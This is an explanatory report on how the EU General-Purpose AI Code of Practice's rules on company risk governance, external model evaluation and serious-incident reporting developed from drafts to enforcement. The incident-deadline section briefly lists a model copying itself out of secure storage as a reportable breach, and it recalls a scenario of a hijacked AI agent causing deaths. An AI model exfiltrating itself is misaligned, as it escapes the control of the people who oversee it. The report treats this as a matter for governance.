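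The paper came out two months before her appointment. It starts by observing that policymakers often lack the technical means to do what they want. For instance, a law can require an independent assessment of a model, but the assessor needs reliable tests and enough access to run them, and the regulator needs a way to verify the result. Reuel and her co-authors catalogued such gaps. One of their categories was operationalisation, which means turning principles and legal requirements into concrete procedures and standards. The AI Office had used nearly the same word when it asked Working Group 4 for policies to "operationalise" risk management.

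Reuel, a doctoral candidate, was less senior than most of the thirteen, though Nitarshan Rajkumar of Working Group 3 was also a doctoral candidate. The AI Office had set no minimum rank. Schaake knew how to get an agreement, Anderljung knew what a regulator might ask for, and Reuel could judge whether a company could comply.

The Commission credited none of the three with experience of running risk management or internal audit in a company, or of handling incident reports for a regulator. Anderljung's time at EY may have come closest. Someone from banking supervision or aviation safety, where these practices are decades old, could have filled the gap without a financial interest in AI. It is not known whether anyone with that background applied.

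### Independence and balance

The call required impartiality as well as freedom from financial interests, and all three had published opinions about technology companies or AI regulation. This was probably unavoidable, because the AI Office accepted publications as proof of expertise, and people who write about AI governance usually think AI should be governed. A stricter reading of impartiality would have excluded most of the field. The better safeguard was to appoint people with different backgrounds and publish their drafts so that others could object.

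Critics included the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who complained in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) that academics were leading the drafting, many of them without legal expertise or experience of technical standards. He thought this mattered because the Code would shape how the Commission enforced the Act. He objected that no procedural rules governed the chairs' work, but said he did not doubt their technical expertise or willingness to listen.

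Ebers had a point about Working Group 4. The only two law professors among the thirteen, Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, both worked on copyright, and the Commission presented none of Working Group 4's leaders as a lawyer. Schaake had made laws for ten years, which is relevant but takes a different skill from drafting a text that must stay within an existing law. The AI Office's legal advice made up for some of this. But Ebers went too far when he wrote that the drafting was taking place without input from Parliament or oversight from member states. The Commission's timeline included Parliament's invitation in December and meetings between the chairs and a group of national representatives.

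The dispute over the companies' access also involved the chairs. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some in civil society blamed both the AI Office and the Code's "architects" for that access, while others praised the process as inclusive. The chairs did attend the separate workshops for providers, but the AI Office had made attendance part of the job before appointing them.

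The Ombudsman complaint that Kroet reported concerned only the consultancies. Neither Ebers nor the campaign groups behind the complaint accused Schaake, Anderljung or Reuel of a conflict of interest. This counts somewhat in favour of the three, since the campaigners were looking for commercial ties to AI companies. However, it is unclear whether the campaigners saw the chairs' declarations.

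## What became of the mandate, from the first draft to enforcement

The chairs published their first draft on 14 November 2024, six weeks after their appointment. Working Group 4's part had eight measures, numbered 15 to 22. Several concerned the Safety and Security Framework, a company's written account of how it assesses and manages systemic risk. The table lists the measures with the legal basis the chairs cited in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

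| Measure | What a company would do | Legal basis cited |
|---|---|---|
| 15. Risk ownership | Give executives and the board responsibility and resources for dealing with systemic risk | Article 55(1), Recital 114 |
| 16. Yearly review | Check whether its Framework is adequate and whether it follows it, and present the result to the board | Article 55(1), Recital 114 |
| 17. Independent experts | Have outsiders test a model before release, and let researchers study it afterwards | Article 55(1), Recital 114 |
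| 18. Serious incidents | Set up ways to identify, document and report incidents and near misses, and plan responses in advance | Article 55(1)(c) |
| 19. Whistleblowing | Protect whistleblowers, and tell staff about an AI Office mailbox if there is one | Article 87 |
| 20. Notifications | Tell the AI Office about very large training runs, send it safety reports before a release, and warn it of substantial risks | Article 52(1), for training runs only |
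| 21. Documentation | Keep evidence that it follows the Code and the Act | Article 53(1)(a) |
| 22. Public transparency | Publish its Framework and safety reports, with some redactions | None |

Measures 15, 16 and 18 roughly match the AI Office's call, which covered internal governance and serious incidents, and Measure 21 supports them. The other four go further because they involve independent experts, the AI Office or the public. Whistleblowing, covered by Measure 19, is a borderline case because reporting channels inside a company are part of its governance, but the measure's only concrete step concerned a mailbox at the AI Office. Participants could have expected some of this, since the consultation had asked about third-party audits and whistleblower protections.

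The Act requires providers to report incidents and to notify the AI Office of very large models, so those measures had a firm legal basis. Measures 15 to 17, on governance and outside testing, depended on the argument that both are ways of mitigating risk. The chairs cited no legal basis for Measure 22, on publishing providers' reports, and it became narrower with each draft. Providers objected that publication was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. Under the final Code they publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

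Measure 20 also became weaker. Providers feared that sending a safety report before a release would become a request for permission, so from the second draft on, the report was due only at release. In the final Code, it can be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office has received an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith.

In December the chairs changed the yearly review to a twice-yearly one, and many participants, especially providers, complained about paperwork. In March the chairs removed the check on whether a company had followed its own Framework. They restored it in July, and the final Code requires a review of the Framework's adequacy and the company's adherence to it at least every twelve months.

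### Who is responsible for the risk

The first draft had only two sentences on what executives and boards should do. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and the other chairs and vice-chairs added much more in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December. The draft included "key performance indicators", which were measures of whether a company was keeping a commitment. A larger company would have a chief risk officer with enough staff, a board committee for systemic risk, and internal auditors who reported directly to that committee, similar to how banks are organised. The chairs wrote that they had added the indicators because participants had suggested stronger oversight, including internal audit.

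Other participants found the result too prescriptive, partly because they thought the indicators were compulsory. The chairs replied that they had not intended this, and they dropped such indicators from the whole Code in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the Commission released on 11 March. But most of the content remained. Under this draft, a company could satisfy the rule on responsibilities by adopting a detailed list of roles or by following one of several existing standards, such as the international risk management standard ISO 31000.

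The final rule is Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) published on 10 July 2025 in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It distinguishes four responsibilities:

- **Oversight.** A board committee, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product, have to manage it. They also manage the response to serious incidents, and they can give managers below them responsibility for particular areas.
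- **Support and monitoring.** Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps the owners, checks on them and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also be in charge of research or product development.
- **Assurance.** Someone such as the head of internal audit tells the board whether all this is adequate, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

The separation between the second and third roles matters most, because the owners are under pressure to launch. The rules are looser for small and medium-sized companies, where one board member can take on the oversight.

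The chairs made the rule stricter than in the March draft by removing the option of simply following a general standard. But they also loosened it by dropping the requirement that internal auditors be organisationally independent of the executives. Under the final text, a company needs only "an internal audit function, or equivalent". A company that has all four roles is presumed to comply, but a company can instead try to show that another arrangement is just as good.

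The Code requires companies to explain to the AI Office, in a report on each model, how they decided to go ahead with a release and why they consider the risk acceptable. This makes the decision easier to examine later, but Commitment 8 does not give anyone, including an executive who disagrees with a launch, the power to stop it.

The commitment also covers resources (staff, money, information and computing power) and a "healthy risk culture". Whistleblowing ended up under risk culture. In December the chairs had restated the main duties in the EU's whistleblower directive. Some participants worried that paraphrasing the law would create legal ambiguity, so in March the chairs reduced the commitment to a promise not to retaliate and a yearly reminder to staff of the AI Office's mailbox, if one existed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said the protections had been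 "seemingly stripped back". In July whistleblowing lost its separate commitment, and non-retaliation became one of seven examples of a healthy risk culture. The directive still applies, but this measure was cut back more than any of the group's others.

### Who checks the model from outside

The dispute over outside checks began in the consultation and continued through all the drafts. In November the chairs asked for "sufficient independent expert testing" before the release of any model with systemic risk. They also asked participants when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how to allow for a still-immature industry of evaluators.

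Providers answered that there were too few qualified evaluators for a strict mandate and that the rule could in practice lead to an approval regime. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. As a compromise, the chairs' second draft required outside assessors only if a company couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. The company would judge for itself whether either condition applied. If it looked for an assessor in good faith and found none, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

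In the third draft the chairs reversed the default and required companies to get an outside assessment of every systemic risk they had identified, unless the model was derived from one that had already passed or was at least as safe as one that had. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this because it made it harder for companies to exempt themselves. Industry bodies disliked it, and some called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The chairs had tried to meet their concerns by postponing the duty until November 2025 and by allowing companies to reject assessors who would not protect trade secrets. They also made clear that the AI Office did not have to be the assessor.

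The final Code kept the new default and dropped the postponement, but it narrowed the task. In March, outsiders were to assess systemic risks, partly by testing the model, whereas the July text only had them evaluate models. For example, an outside evaluator may test whether a model can find security flaws in software, while the company estimates how much harm would follow. The evaluators must be financially independent of the company and get adequate access and enough time, which the chairs suggested should be at least 20 business days in most cases. Access for outside evaluators after release, previously part of the same commitment, moved to the rules on monitoring models already on the market.

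*GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Dutch organisation ALLAI, listed the requirement among the Code's strengths but pointed to potential loopholes. There are at least two. A company decides for itself whether its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, though it must justify this to the AI Office. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone adequately qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

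Much therefore depends on who counts as a qualified evaluator. The final Code requires expertise in the risk concerned, experience in testing models and good information security, but people could easily disagree about who meets these criteria. In March the chairs had planned for the AI Office to recognise assessors, but the final rule omits this option. In June 2026, almost a year after the Code came out, the AI Office issued a call for experts on the qualifications of external evaluators.

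### How quickly companies must report incidents

Incident reporting met little resistance, probably because the Act already required it. Participants mostly wanted to know what counted as an incident and how quickly it had to be reported. In December the chairs settled on the Act's own definition of a serious incident, but they didn't specify how many days companies had to report one. They also told companies to concentrate on incidents that were easier to identify, giving deaths and infrastructure failures as examples but not violations of fundamental rights.

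A number of participants objected to that passage, and it was gone by March. The chairs also introduced fixed deadlines, which they adapted from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Under Commitment 9 of the final Code, a company must send its first report within:

- **2 days** of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes someone stealing the model or the model copying itself out of secure storage
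- **10 days** of a person's death
- **15 days** of serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or of a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights

The time limit for reporting starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days. It must keep its records for at least five years. The period was twelve months in the December draft and rose to three years in the March draft, after participants had asked for a longer one.

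The reporting deadline, however, became looser between March and July. The March text required companies to report "immediately", with a number of days as the outer limit, and the final text kept only the limit.

The invented blackout from the section on the group's remit, in which an attacker hijacks an AI agent and two people die, shows how the deadlines work. The two-day deadline covers "irreversible" disruption, which arguably excludes a blackout that ends in the morning. If it does, the developer has ten days, because people died. Either deadline runs only from when the developer learns of its model's role, which could be weeks later if the software firm in between doesn't tell it.

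This could reward a company for not looking for incidents. The chairs therefore required companies to search for them in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report one. A company that learned of an incident late because it had not searched these sources would have broken a different part of the same commitment.

### One chapter, nine authors

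The cover of the Safety and Security chapter names all nine leaders of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4, and in a joint statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* they say they led the drafting of the whole chapter. Commitments 8 and 9 are therefore hard to credit to Working Group 4 alone, although they correspond closely to its remit. The final text no longer has a separate part for governance. Samwald and colleagues count Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 as governance measures, but the yearly review is now in the commitment on the Framework, and outside evaluation is in an appendix on testing.

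Readers therefore cannot tell from the chapter whether Schaake, Anderljung or Reuel wrote a particular rule, or argued for or against a change. The explanations in the second and third drafts give the chairs' reasons collectively and usually attribute requests to "stakeholders" or "providers", without naming a company.

### What companies had written down

In December 2025, five months after the Code came out, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the published frameworks of twelve AI companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how it identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

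Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The risk officer and internal audit correspond to the third and fourth responsibilities in Commitment 8, so most of the companies had documented little for half of the commitment.

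The study does not prove that companies were breaking the Code, because Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, and a company may have internal auditors without mentioning them. The scores also involve judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper that three of the same authors co-wrote. Companies had published the frameworks after the voluntary commitments made in Seoul, and a signatory can give the AI Office a fuller version than the public one. Still, the Code requires the AI Office's version to describe who is responsible for what, so a signatory with a risk officer has no reason to leave the post out.

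The same study suggests that the gap is not hard to close. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with 28% if it did the same in risk analysis. A likely reason is that governance practices such as audit committees are long established in other industries, while nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks of advanced AI.

The paper also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. The Code requires a signatory to include a record of what it changed and why with every update of its Framework, and to give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days.

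### Interpretation and enforcement

Commitment 8 gives companies a lot of leeway through terms such as "suitable", "as appropriate" and "or equivalent". On 28 October 2026 DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, published a report on how to interpret the commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The report concentrates on the four responsibilities, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It analyses the rule's wording, context and purpose, compares the rule with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist for companies.

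The report came almost three months after the Commission could begin to enforce the rules, which was late for companies that had been setting up these roles since the summer of 2025. The duties for new models had applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order a recall until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Until then, the AI Office could help companies comply but could not force them to.

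The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. In the autumn it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. This does not mean that either company broke the rules. The questions concern the one part of Working Group 4's remit with an explicit basis in the Act, so a company cannot avoid them by declining to sign the Code. For signatories, the Commission can also use the deadlines in Commitment 9 to judge whether a report was late.
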